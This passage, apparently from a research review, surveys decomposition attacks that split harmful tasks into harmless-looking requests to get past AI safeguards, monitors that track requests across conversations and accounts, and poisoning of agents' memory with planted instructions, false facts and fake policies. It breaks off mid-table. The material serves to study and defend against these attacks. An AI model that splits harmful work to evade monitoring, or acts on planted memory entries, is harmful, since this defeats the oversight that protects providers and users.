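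The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a chart of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. GPT-4o turned the completed templates into written tasks and later split each task into three to nine requests, six on average.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested whether each request looked benign by showing it to three guard models without the rest of the task. On average, each guard model passed between 96.5% and 97.3% of the requests. In a random sample of 150, human reviewers agreed with the guard models' labels about 95% to 99% of the time. Even if a guard model flags only 3% of requests at random, about 17% of six-request tasks will contain at least one flagged request.

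The guard models read only the text of each request, so the percentages overstate how strong the check is. In some tasks, a request refers to a file that an earlier step produced, and the harmful detail is in that file. A careful reviewer who opened the file might well object. These requests differ from the question about the church steps, which has no hidden harmful detail.

Seven agents then attempted every task, both whole and split. The researchers cleared the conversation between the requests of a split task, so the only trace of earlier steps was the agent's changes to the files and databases. They counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as successful only if the final result passed every check.

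| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six of the agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Successes, same six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Successes, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the problem also affects newer models. These two completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same developers, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of the runs and attributed this to overthinking. Refusals explain few of the failures on split tasks. Across the seven agents, 68% to 97% of the failures came from mistakes in using the software, which should become rarer as agents improve.

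The researchers also gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It attempted all 253 and completed none, which confirms that the tasks need a capable agent. But this model is a very weak baseline by 2026 standards. GLM-5.3, one of the six agents that usually refused, has freely available weights, and a version with its refusals trained away might not need the tasks split.

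An attacker who splits a harmful question into harmless ones can combine the answers in private, but the steps of a DecompBench agent task combine in the company's own databases and files. A defender who checks those records could therefore notice that the audit log has changed, even if every request that led to the change looked routine.

### What investigators have found in practice

Real attackers split tasks too, but they usually combine this with other methods, so it is hard to tell how much the splitting achieved. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the operation into technical tasks that each looked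 legitimate on its own, and Claude carried them out without being told the wider purpose. But the operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part.

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. The study lists splitting work across sessions and files as one of several simple methods that got past models' safeguards. Claiming to own the target was among the most common. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, picks out one toolkit as the clearest example of decomposition. In it, more than a dozen agents shared the work and none held the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models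 objected. It concluded that safeguards evaluate each request on its own, so a small, harmless-looking fragment of an operation rarely triggers them.

Talos does not count how many attackers split their tasks or how often splitting failed, and the logs come only from people careless enough to leave them behind. The logs show that the method is in ordinary criminal use, but they provide no success rate to compare with the laboratory results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the approach Anthropic documented in the espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

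Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the espionage campaign because of its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second. A more patient group could have sent the same requests at the pace of an ordinary programmer.

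## Monitoring requests across users and accounts

A provider has to search its log of all customers' requests to catch a more patient group. The treasure-hunt player leaves three entries in that log, about arches, steps and benches. These would be hard to pick out, even with a very accurate monitor, because nearly all the other entries come from innocent people.

### Ten attackers among a million users

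Suppose a provider has a million users, and ten of them are splitting up harmful tasks. Its monitor flags 90% of attackers and 1% of innocent users. It flags nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is an attacker.

If π is the share of users who are attackers, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the monitor's precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

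Because there are so few attackers, the share of flagged users who are attackers depends almost entirely on f. Detecting every attacker would add only one more to the list. For half the flagged users to be attackers, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

The harm from false positives depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it bans every flagged user, 10,000 innocent people lose the service. If it uses the flag to trigger another check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently, about eight attackers and 100 innocent users remain flagged. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a microbiologist's questions that set off one check will probably set off the other.

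### Following one task as it unfolds

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that estimates, after each new request in a conversation, the probability that all the requests so far serve a harmful goal. Cumulative Query Auditing does much the same for conversations that escalate. To test the monitor, Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a set of tasks split into steps, and labelled the step at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. The monitor succeeds if it flags the conversation at or before that step. They found that inserting random innocent requests between the steps made harmful tasks harder to recognise.

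AUC does not measure the timing of flags, so Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark to test it. The benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts, including the 582 harmful and 583 innocent agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. The model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools. Other transcripts contain prompt injections or end with the agent refusing.

Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

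The benchmark compares 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, each using Gemma 4 as the monitor and allowed to flag 10% of innocent transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | Split tasks flagged | First flag in the window | AUC, prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
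| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotations that another model call picks out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

Monitors that judge the text of a conversation did little better than chance at detecting injections. This is probably because the innocent transcripts contained the same injected instruction, which the agent ignored, so only the agent's actions distinguished them from the attack transcripts.

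On split tasks, nearly all the flags outside the window came too early. Counting these as failures is debatable, because an early flag still stops the attack. But many of the early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm and that innocent users may also take. With most models, monitors that judge actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent went on to refuse at the point where harm would have begun.

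A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a real service, since it would interrupt 100,000 of every million innocent conversations. These transcripts are also easier to monitor than the treasure hunt because the agent carries out the whole harmful job in one conversation, which helps explain why a monitor that reads only the agent's current message does so well.

### Looking across accounts

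Attackers can spread requests over many accounts as well as many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI companies that harvest Claude's answers to train their own models, buying access from resellers who spread the traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned. A single account can also hide many users. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examines operators who pass a service on to other people while keeping control of the underlying account.

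Campaigns of this size can still be revealed by their behaviour. Anthropic detected one, which it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic was redirected to that model within 24 hours.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for smaller attacks by grouping similar requests from different accounts. Davis Brown also led the work on the per-user buffer, which an attacker can escape by using several accounts. In the new system, an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the most similar cluster of earlier requests. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries.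 If their combined score passes a threshold, or a new request looks fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

When innocent conversations outnumbered attack conversations ten to one, the new system caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of innocent conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.72% of innocent conversations. At a hundred to one, the new system caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, each with wrongful refusals in 1.47% of innocent conversations. For 272 attack conversations among 27,200 innocent ones, that rate means about 400 wrongly interrupted conversations.

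In the example with ten attackers among a million users, attackers are a thousand times rarer than that. Brown and colleagues report that their method's advantage narrows as the volume of innocent traffic becomes very large, and conclude that it helps but doesn't solve the problem. The method also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused similar wording under different accounts.

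### Matching requests by their purpose

Clustering by meaning works if the pieces of a task resemble one another. A question about a bridge and one about a pier may not be similar enough, even if both serve the same treasure hunt. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to match such requests by their purpose. It assumes that the provider has no usable identity information, only a stream of anonymous requests from all users mixed together.

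TwinGate uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a vector. One is an off-the-shelf encoder that captures what a request is about. The other learns from harmful tasks that models have split into pieces, and its job is to place pieces of the same task close together. For a harmful piece i with vector zᵢ, training minimises

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p ln[exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_j exp(zᵢ·z_j/τ)],

where p runs over P(i), the other pieces of the same task in the training batch, j runs over everything else in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when a piece is much closer to its own task's pieces than to anything else. Innocent requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful pieces without pulling them towards each other. The training data also include the original harmful request, which gives dissimilar pieces a common point to gather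 around.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate first uses the off-the-shelf encoder to look for a near-duplicate in its history. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise it compares the request's purpose with that of every stored request, and blocks the new request if any of them is similar enough. Requiring two matches instead of one reduced the share of harmful tasks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

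In the treasure hunt, the question about the arches would pass, because TwinGate would have nothing yet to match it with. It might then block the question about the steps. If a parent with a pushchair later asked the same thing, the system would find the player's question in its history and block the parent too.

The researchers tested TwinGate on tasks that were not in its training data, drawn from a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It caught more than 76% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. A sequential monitor that used a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of innocent requests. However, a task counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one piece, and an attacker may manage without that piece. A rate of 0.2% also still means up to 2,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million innocent ones.

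Live attacks are a stricter test because the attacker has to obtain the complete result. TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. When the attacker knew the system and adapted to it, the rate rose only to 18%.

### One log, two possible outcomes

About three months after TwinGate, its first author, Bowen Sun, led a study that suggests the opposite. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what any monitor could achieve, however well it understands language. They distinguish a linkable group, which is the set of requests that a service can connect to each other, from an access coalition, which is a party that can combine the answers. A family's shared account is one linkable group but may contain several coalitions, while a party with three unconnected accounts is one coalition spread across three linkable groups.

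Three new accounts might ask the travel assistant about the arches, the steps and the benches. All three could belong to the player, or they could belong to an engineer, a parent with a pushchair and someone with a bad knee, who never meet. If the wording, times and account details are the same in both cases, the logs are identical.

Any monitor must then treat the two worlds alike. It receives the same first request and, given the same random numbers, makes the same decision, so its history is also the same when each later request arrives. If it allows all three questions, the player finds locker 6 in one world, but nobody learns the locker number in the other. A better language model, embeddings, suspicion scores or a filter on the answers wouldn't help, because the log they use is the same in both worlds.

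The argument proves that two such worlds are possible, but it doesn't prove that they are equally likely. Players may well be more likely than strangers to send three related questions from new accounts within ten minutes, and a monitor can use that difference. Sun and colleagues therefore also calculate how much protection a provider can get when the log contains hints about who belongs together.

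### When newcomers give the attacker away

The hardest case is when nothing distinguishes the player's questions from those of innocent people. Suppose that in a typical week 20 innocent people ask about the arches, 50 about the steps and 30 about the benches. The assistant can stop the player by refusing all questions about the arches, but it then also refuses 20 innocent people. If it does this in half of all weeks, chosen at random, it stops half of all players and refuses an average of ten innocent people a week.

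Sun and colleagues prove that no policy can do better against an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece. Let d be the number of innocent requests for a task's least requested piece, D the sum of d over all protected tasks, and B the expected number of innocent refusals. The lowest attack success rate that a policy can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

The player's question about the arches could be any of the 21, so a policy with some chance of blocking it must, on average, be as likely to block each of the other 20.

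Accounts can help the assistant separate the player's questions from innocent ones. Suppose the tourist office sends nearly all the innocent questions about the arches from one account, while the player uses a new account each time. The assistant can then answer the tourist office and refuse questions about the arches from new accounts, which stops the player while refusing few innocent questions. But if every innocent visitor also uses a new account, this rule refuses everyone who asks about the arches.

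Security against a single attempt depends on how innocent requests are grouped into accounts. In the study's data, a policy with perfect information about each request's purpose could stop every attack while denying about 0.80% of comparable innocent requests, if those requests came from familiar accounts. If each innocent user had a new account, it had to deny 17.54%. When attackers can make repeated attempts, even the grouping into familiar accounts no longer provides reliable protection.

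### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

To test real defences, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks from computer security, which together need 365 pieces of code, and ran them only in a sandbox. Commercial models refused the whole tasks but answered separate requests for the pieces. The researchers also generated 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces in harmless settings, and ran the resulting code to confirm that it did the same job. They added 1.5 million ordinary requests from public datasets.

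A policy was allowed to deny at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The ten policies were eight defences that a provider could build, a baseline with no defence, and a privileged policy that was given the exact piece each request supplied. None of them stopped the attacks while staying within the limits. The table gives results for six of them when the attacker makes one attempt.

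| Policy | Attack success | Matched innocent requests denied | Ordinary requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Running list of pieces, matched by similarity | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Running list of pieces, with perfect recognition | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

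The policy with perfect recognition keeps one list for all users and refuses any request that would complete a task. It stops every attack, but it also refuses more than a fifth of the innocent people who want the same code, because it can't distinguish earlier pieces that went to one person from those that went to several. A hypothetical policy that also had information on who combined the answers would stop every attack without refusing any innocent person.

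The other defences had the same difficulty. The researchers tried 1,381 threshold settings on a further set of tasks that were not used in training. At the median setting, a defence blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched innocent ones. The running summary reduced attack success to 2.54% on these tasks, but it also blocked 64.73% of the matched innocent requests.

An average over all traffic can hide this problem. In one simulation, matched requests made up only 0.061% of innocent traffic. A policy that denied a quarter of them would have an overall false-positive rate of about 0.016%. That rate looks excellent, but nearly everyone the policy refused would be a programmer with a legitimate need for that code.

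The experiment is less conclusive about the practical defences. Four of them relied on a small judge model that read at most 400 characters of each request. In almost all the matched requests, those characters contained only background text and not the actual question. A provider could build better defences. Sun and colleagues also assigned the role of attacker at random among requests for the same piece, so the wording couldn't reveal who was attacking. This is a fair test of the theory, but it doesn't show that real attackers are as hard to identify from their wording.

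Results also depended on how many innocent users requested the same pieces. With about one matched innocent request per attack request, the running summary reduced the success rate of single attempts on new tasks to 39.77%. With more than eleven, no policy within the limits reduced it below 99.43%. Harmful tasks that use common programming functions are therefore probably much harder to protect against than tasks whose pieces few others need.

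### Whether the test refutes TwinGate

The adapted TwinGate blocked nothing, which seems hard to reconcile with its developers' results. Part of the explanation is that the adaptation cut each request off after 64 tokens, so the encoders typically received less than 5% of it, and much of that was standard text shared by many requests. The approximate search also failed to find the closest earlier request for most of the attack pieces.

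Sun and colleagues repaired these defects and tested the encoder again. It could now distinguish requests for the protected pieces from ordinary ones (AUC 0.78), but it did no better than chance at distinguishing attack requests from matched innocent ones (AUC 0.496). Nearly every request had a similarity of at least 0.999 to an earlier one, so there was still no threshold that let innocent users through and stopped the attackers.

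This is weak evidence against TwinGate's method. The system was trained on pieces of general harmful requests, while the new test used programming requests that often ran to more than a thousand tokens, and the researchers did not retrain it on such material. Its encoder represented almost all of these requests as nearly identical, probably because they were too unlike its training data. Retraining might well restore much of its ability to recognise a request's purpose.

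But the policy with perfect recognition shows that recognition alone would not be enough. The two studies differ most in their innocent users. TwinGate took its innocent users from general collections of instructions and chats, where few people are likely to want the same pieces as an attacker. In the later study, thousands of innocent requests asked for exactly those pieces. TwinGate's rate of 0.2% is therefore believable for ordinary traffic but is weak evidence about cases like the parent with the pushchair. A provider could reasonably use such a system for tasks with unusual pieces, as long as it measured false positives separately among people who work on the same subjects.

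### Adding information that the log lacks

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the log, or some control over what users can do with the answers. Verified identity is the most direct option, because it lets the provider judge requests from several accounts together when they belong to one person. However, an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's checks for its API covered organisations and not their individual users. Such a check can link everything a company sends without showing which employee sent it. Even perfect identification leaves a gap, because three friends can each ask one question and share the answers.

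Verification also takes away anonymity, which matters to a journalist or to someone asking about an illness. Privacy-preserving credentials might preserve some of it by letting people prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. But cross-account monitoring still requires the provider to keep and compare everyone's requests. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance, and TwinGate is an example even though it uses no names. Its developers note that storing requests indefinitely would violate privacy principles, and they found that it still worked well when it could store only a quarter of the traffic.

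Providers can instead make it harder to use many new accounts by charging a fee, imposing a waiting period or setting a low limit on early use. This should work best against large operations. At $5 per account, the network of 20,000 would have cost $100,000 to set up, but an attacker who needed six accounts for a six-part task would pay $30. The fee might also put off students, and a waiting period delays every honest new user.

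Scoped authorisation gives particular people permission for particular kinds of work, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* says the programme gives verified defenders more capable and permissive models. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, their requests must concern systems they own or have permission to test, and individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants also go through a government ID check, and that members who don't meet the account-security requirement return to standard access.

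A provider can use such a programme to restrict sensitive work for the general public without refusing all the professionals who need it. The programme does less against split tasks, because the pieces look harmless and so remain available to users with standard access. The provider would have to restrict the pieces too, and then a self-taught programmer without the right documents would lose access to ordinary help.

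Control over outputs works best when an agent does the whole job on the provider's own systems. The provider can keep the code in a sandbox, check what the finished program does and release it only if it passes. This lets the provider inspect the assembled pieces, regardless of who requested them. Customers wait longer, however, and have less freedom to take unfinished work elsewhere. This control is of little use for plain answers, because users can copy anything they can read.

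## Clean entries that build up in an agent's memory

An agent with persistent memory keeps its own log and uses it to decide what to do. Anyone who can get entries into that memory may be able to influence the agent weeks later, when an innocent user interacts with it.

Suppose the travel assistant saves notes as it works. In March it notes that a guest praised the Harbour's breakfast, in April that the Station's lift broke down, and in May that the Harbour has repainted its rooms. Every note is true, and each comes from a different conversation. When a traveller asks for a hotel in July, the assistant loads its notes and recommends the Harbour.

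### The gap between writing and use

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe agent memory as a repeating cycle. Let Mₜ₋₁ be the memory left by the previous session, xₜ the user's new request and sₜ the record of the new session. Then

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ).

The retrieval step ρ selects entries relevant to the request, and the system puts them in the context. After the session, the writing step U updates the memory. It may save text unchanged, or extract facts and preferences, merge them with older ones and link related notes. Many agents also search a store of shared documents, such as a company's policies, in much the same way. Retrieval usually ranks entries by how close they are in meaning to the request. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that it never checks whether the entries are trustworthy.

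When an entry is written to an agent's memory, a defender can inspect it but can't know which request will later retrieve it, or which other entries will be retrieved with it. Checking at retrieval is also difficult because the request is ordinary, the entry looks like the agent's own knowledge, and there may be no record of the web page or guest that supplied it.

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original entry stays in memory, from propagation, where the agent acts on that entry and then saves new entries with the same content. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible to poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that write to and retrieve from memory more aggressively are easier to exploit.

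An entry can pass every filter and still be harmful. A careful reviewer would allow a true note about breakfast, but not an instruction for the assistant to send the traveller's address to a stranger when it next makes a booking. Most research on memory poisoning concerns harmful entries like the second.

### One planted entry that waits

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study "sleeper attacks" in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. In the planting stage, an agent reads an attacker's text, for example in a tool's output, and keeps it without doing any harm. In the trigger stage, a later, innocent request leads the agent to act on the attacker's text.

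The text can remain in the conversation history, in memory, or in a reusable skill, a saved guide that the agent reads before doing a particular type of task. The researchers tested three kinds of content: an instruction to carry out later, an incomplete instruction that makes the agent ask the user for the missing details, and a false value for a saved fact. They ran their 1,896 cases mostly on simulated tools and used fixed rules to check whether the agent took the harmful action with the attacker's values.

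The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three kinds of content, weighted by the number of cases of each. In the first column, the attacker's text includes a request for immediate action.

| Model | Immediate | History | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 61% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 47% | 45% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 46% | 31% | 47% |
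| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2% | 26% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6% | 54% | 28% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 1% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

A model's resistance to immediate attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to delayed ones. GPT-5.4 almost never obeyed the attack text when it first read it, but two in five attacks worked when the text reappeared as part of a skill.

Of the three kinds of content, false facts worked best, with average success rates of 68.9% in conversation history, 58.8% in skills and 40.7% in memory. An agent that relies on a false fact does what the user asked, but with the wrong value. In one run, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent used a product number the attacker had supplied. False facts also come closest to clean entries, because a wrong product number looks just like a right one.

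Li and colleagues measured planting an instruction in memory separately from triggering it. When the attacker left an instruction to be stored, agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs but carried out the harmful action in only 32.4%. In about half of all runs, therefore, agents updated memory but did no visible harm, and a test that counted only harmful actions would have recorded these runs as failed attacks.

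Many of those failures were temporary. When the write had succeeded but the attack had not, the researchers triggered the attack again in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the success rate rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for instructions saved in memory, and from 60.7% to 94.3% for false facts. A second try alone doesn't explain the increase for instructions, since two independent tries at 41.0% would succeed at least once only 65% of the time. The rate for instructions saved in skills rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Starting a new conversation after a suspected attack may therefore make things worse unless someone also inspects the memory.

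Li and colleagues also compared three defences on four of the models. The rule defence adds warnings about reliability to the agent's instructions. In the guard defence, a filter model reads tool results and marks unsafe content as untrusted. In the runtime defence, a monitor trained on agents' behaviour reads tool results and can also block a proposed write to memory or skills.

| Defence | All four models | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
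|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 42.4% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 14.7% |
| Rule | 21.4% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 34.2% | 13.3% |
| Guard | 19.8% | 22.0% | 16.9% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Runtime | 16.4% | 16.9% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 11.3% |

About half of the attacks worked even against the runtime defence, although many of the entries contained explicit instructions. The defence would probably do worse against entries that contain only true statements.

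### A false policy that becomes a trusted one

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a planted document with no visible sign of an attack. Three agents produce reports for a financial or healthcare organisation. One looks up the rules, another summarises them, and the third writes the report. All three search one shared store, which holds the planted document and 90 genuine background documents.

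In what Ahad and colleagues call a trust laundering chain, the attacker uploads a single document through the ordinary form. It reads like a compliance policy, but it leads the agents to include something the real rules forbid, such as customers' identification numbers. The store keeps the text without recording who supplied it. In later sessions, the agents retrieve it alongside the genuine policies and follow it.

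The researchers wrote 70 such documents and focused on the 65 that affected the main test model. These raised the share of outputs containing the forbidden identifier by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points across five models. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model cited the document as its authority in its reasoning. With 14 of the most effective documents, the share of compliant outputs fell to 19% of its initial level within five sessions and was still at that level after twenty.

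Two of the four safety filters, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected nothing at any stage, even though AprielGuard's developers had trained it on memory poisoning. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs. WildGuard flagged 30% of the final outputs and about 14% of the documents at upload. The paper's abstract says that all four filters detected nothing, but its detailed results contradict this.

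The researchers then gave 64 of the resulting failures to three existing methods for finding out why an agent went wrong. The actual cause was always the document in memory.

| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrowing the log down by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Going through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

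Only one of the three methods therefore supports the claim that investigators would blame the model every time. But none of the methods was reliable, and an organisation that wrongly blames the model may retrain it and leave the document in the store, so the violations return.

Ahad and colleagues also prove that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce exactly the same logs. The argument about unlinkable accounts was similar, in that two different situations left the same log. Here, though, an investigator can also change the agents' memory and rerun them. The researchers removed stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the agents until the violation disappeared. This method found the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

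The main remedy proposed is a provenance label. When someone outside the organisation uploads a document, the system marks it as external and saves the mark with the text. Whenever an agent retrieves a marked document, a program removes any instructions about which data fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An earlier defence, FIDES, kept its labels only for the current session. It lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and all 101 of those attacks succeeded.

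The program looks for fixed patterns, so an attacker could get past it by rewording the instructions. An agent might also summarise the external document and save the summary as internal, which would remove the external label.

The planted policies were not benign, because someone who knew the organisation's real rules should have rejected them, though they were plausible enough to pass human raters who didn't know about the attack. The results also mostly concern a single document rather than a build-up, since the attack usually took full effect as soon as one agent retrieved that document. The paper discusses using several narrower documents, each aimed at one agent, but does not test this.

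### How storage turns a remark into a fact

Memory systems can remove the source and any expression of doubt from honest entries too. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products a remark that a user had mentioned Alice being promoted to administrator. Both always rewrote it as a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, while a simpler store that kept the original words never did.

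The agents that read these memories responded much more to confident wording than to the source. They usually granted Alice access when her role was written as a fact, even if it was attributed to an unnamed user, but did so far less often when she was described as "probably" an administrator.

Stored memory also led to wrong decisions without an attacker. In one test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the memory system never received. An agent using the stored memory wrongly granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other.

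Adding the word "unverified" to the memory helped only partly. With one product, five models still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests, compared with 72% without the tag. An instruction to distrust the memory made the agents refer every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. When they could check a reliable staff directory as well, the three models tested made the right decision every time. These are small, constructed tests, but they help explain why Ahad and colleagues' label worked better than Kwon's tag. A program acted on the label, while the tag worked only if it affected the model's decision.

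An agent can lose a date in the same way. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the procedure without the date, it may send a payment to an obsolete account in July. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that checking the stored wording later cannot recover what the system discarded.

### Harm that needs several entries

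*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on entries that do harm together. In one group of its 1,227 cases, the attacker spreads a false belief over several plausible statements. A harmless equivalent would be to tell the travel assistant on one day that the Harbour has two booking desks, on another that the new desk answers faster, and on a third to give it a wrong telephone number for the new desk.

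The table shows how often a stored attack changed the answer in the way the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

| What the attacker stores | No defence | Consistency check at writing | Weighting sources at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% | 43.7% |
| Several plausible entries | 51.7% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| One entry that waits for a particular request | 76.7% | 27.8% | 71.8% |

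Checking entries as they were written to memory stopped most of the openly harmful ones but was much weaker against the rest. Weighting entries by the reliability of their sources did little against single entries but worked fairly well against groups of entries, probably because a group attack needs all its entries and the weighted ranking often left one out.

Gao and colleagues measured this dependence by removing entries and asking again. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the answer when they remove one entry or the other, and Δ₁₂ the change when they remove both. The interaction is

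Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

If removing either entry alone undoes the whole attack, all three changes are equal and Ω is positive. If each entry contributes independently, Ω is zero. If either entry is enough for the attack without the other, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are zero and Ω is negative. The average Ω was 0.176, so the entries tended to depend on each other rather than contribute independently. Removing all the planted pieces restored the correct answer in 88.9% of cases. The forty hotel notes are different, because the assistant would probably still recommend the Harbour if one of them were removed.

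Memory entries can also make an agent less safe as they build up, even when every entry is benign. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that saved and reused what they had learned from harmless tasks. Attacks on these agents soon succeeded more often, and none of the models recovered its original level of safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer-service agent stayed safe for many rounds, then suddenly became unsafe at round 60. However, a comparison with an agent that has no memory is needed to tell whether memory caused such a change. In one test in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), unsafe behaviour increased in agents with and without memory because the incoming emails had changed.

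| Work | What enters memory | Is each entry benign? | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An instruction for later, or a false fact | No, though a false fact can be hard to spot | A single delayed entry |
| Ahad and colleagues | A false policy | No, but it looks genuine | A single delayed entry |
| Kwon | A tentative remark that storage turns into a fact | Yes, in the test without an attacker | A single delayed entry |
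| Gao and colleagues | Several plausible statements | Plausible, but not all true | Accumulation |
| *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* | Lessons from harmless tasks | Yes | Accumulation without an attacker |

None of these experiments tests the exact hotel case, in which someone with a stake in the Harbour supplies only true notes over several months. Hu and colleagues built misleading feeds from true posts, and their work suggests the attack could succeed if the notes reach the context together. Retrieval may prevent that, since the agents in *The Misattribution Gap* received only three documents per search. But a system that merges old notes could reduce forty of them to one entry, "guests prefer the Harbour", which would take up only one of the three places.

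### Tracing a wrong belief to three entries

Suppose a traveller asks in June why the assistant never suggests the Station. The operator finds entry D in the assistant's memory, along with a record of its source.

| Entry | Content | Source | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The traveller has a bad knee | The traveller, 2 March | The traveller says otherwise |
| B | The Station's lift is broken | A guest, 9 March | 9 April |
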